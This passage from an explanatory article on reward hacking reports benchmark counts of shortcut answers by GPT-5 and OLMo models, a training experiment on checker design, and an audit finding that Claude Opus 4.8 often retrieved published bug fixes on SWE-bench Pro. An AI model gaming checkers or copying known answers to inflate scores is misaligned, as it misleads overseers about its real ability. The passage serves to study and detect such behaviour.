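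On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave four answers of this kind, GPT-5 Mini gave 83 at its high reasoning setting and GPT-5 Nano gave 368 at its medium setting. Most came from the harder half of the tasks. Models that had not been trained with automatically checked rewards gave none. But such training does not always lead to the shortcut. OLMo-3 32B gave no such answers, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with more reinforcement learning, gave 13. On AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, the newer GPT-5.4 Mini also has no such answers.

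A training experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, with only the checker different between them. With the ordinary checker, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the training reward used renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. Changing the cases prevented the exploit without changing how the scores were combined.

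### Looking up the published fix

An agent can also pass every test with correct code that it didn't work out itself. In SWE-bench Pro, agents must fix real bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. A model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Agents usually found the fix on the web, but sometimes took it from the record of later changes stored with the code.

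Cursor then removed that history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The audit suggests that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix for about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved around three quarters of those tasks without help. No one could tell from the original scores that the agent had often taken a shortcut it didn't need.

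Even new hidden tests would not detect this exploit, because the copied fix is correct. Evaluators need a record of how the agent worked to detect it, and control over what the agent can access to prevent it. Copying the fix counts as reward hacking only because the score is supposed to measure problem-solving ability. A user who just wants a bug fixed may be happy for the agent to find an existing solution.

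### Which exploits people notice

Most of the recorded exploits passed every available case, but these examples give no useful estimate of how often each kind of exploit occurs. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so striking stories were more likely to be included. EvilGenie and the overwritten test function were deliberately set up to make particular exploits easy.

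Compensation is especially easy to miss because a program that passes most tests and fails a few looks like an ordinary unfinished program, whereas a deleted answer file is clearly suspicious once someone finds it. Gabor and colleagues point out that studies can overlook reward hacking if they examine only programs that pass every test. In rubric training, researchers found the loss of appropriateness by comparing average scores, and a collection of striking individual exploits would probably have left it out.
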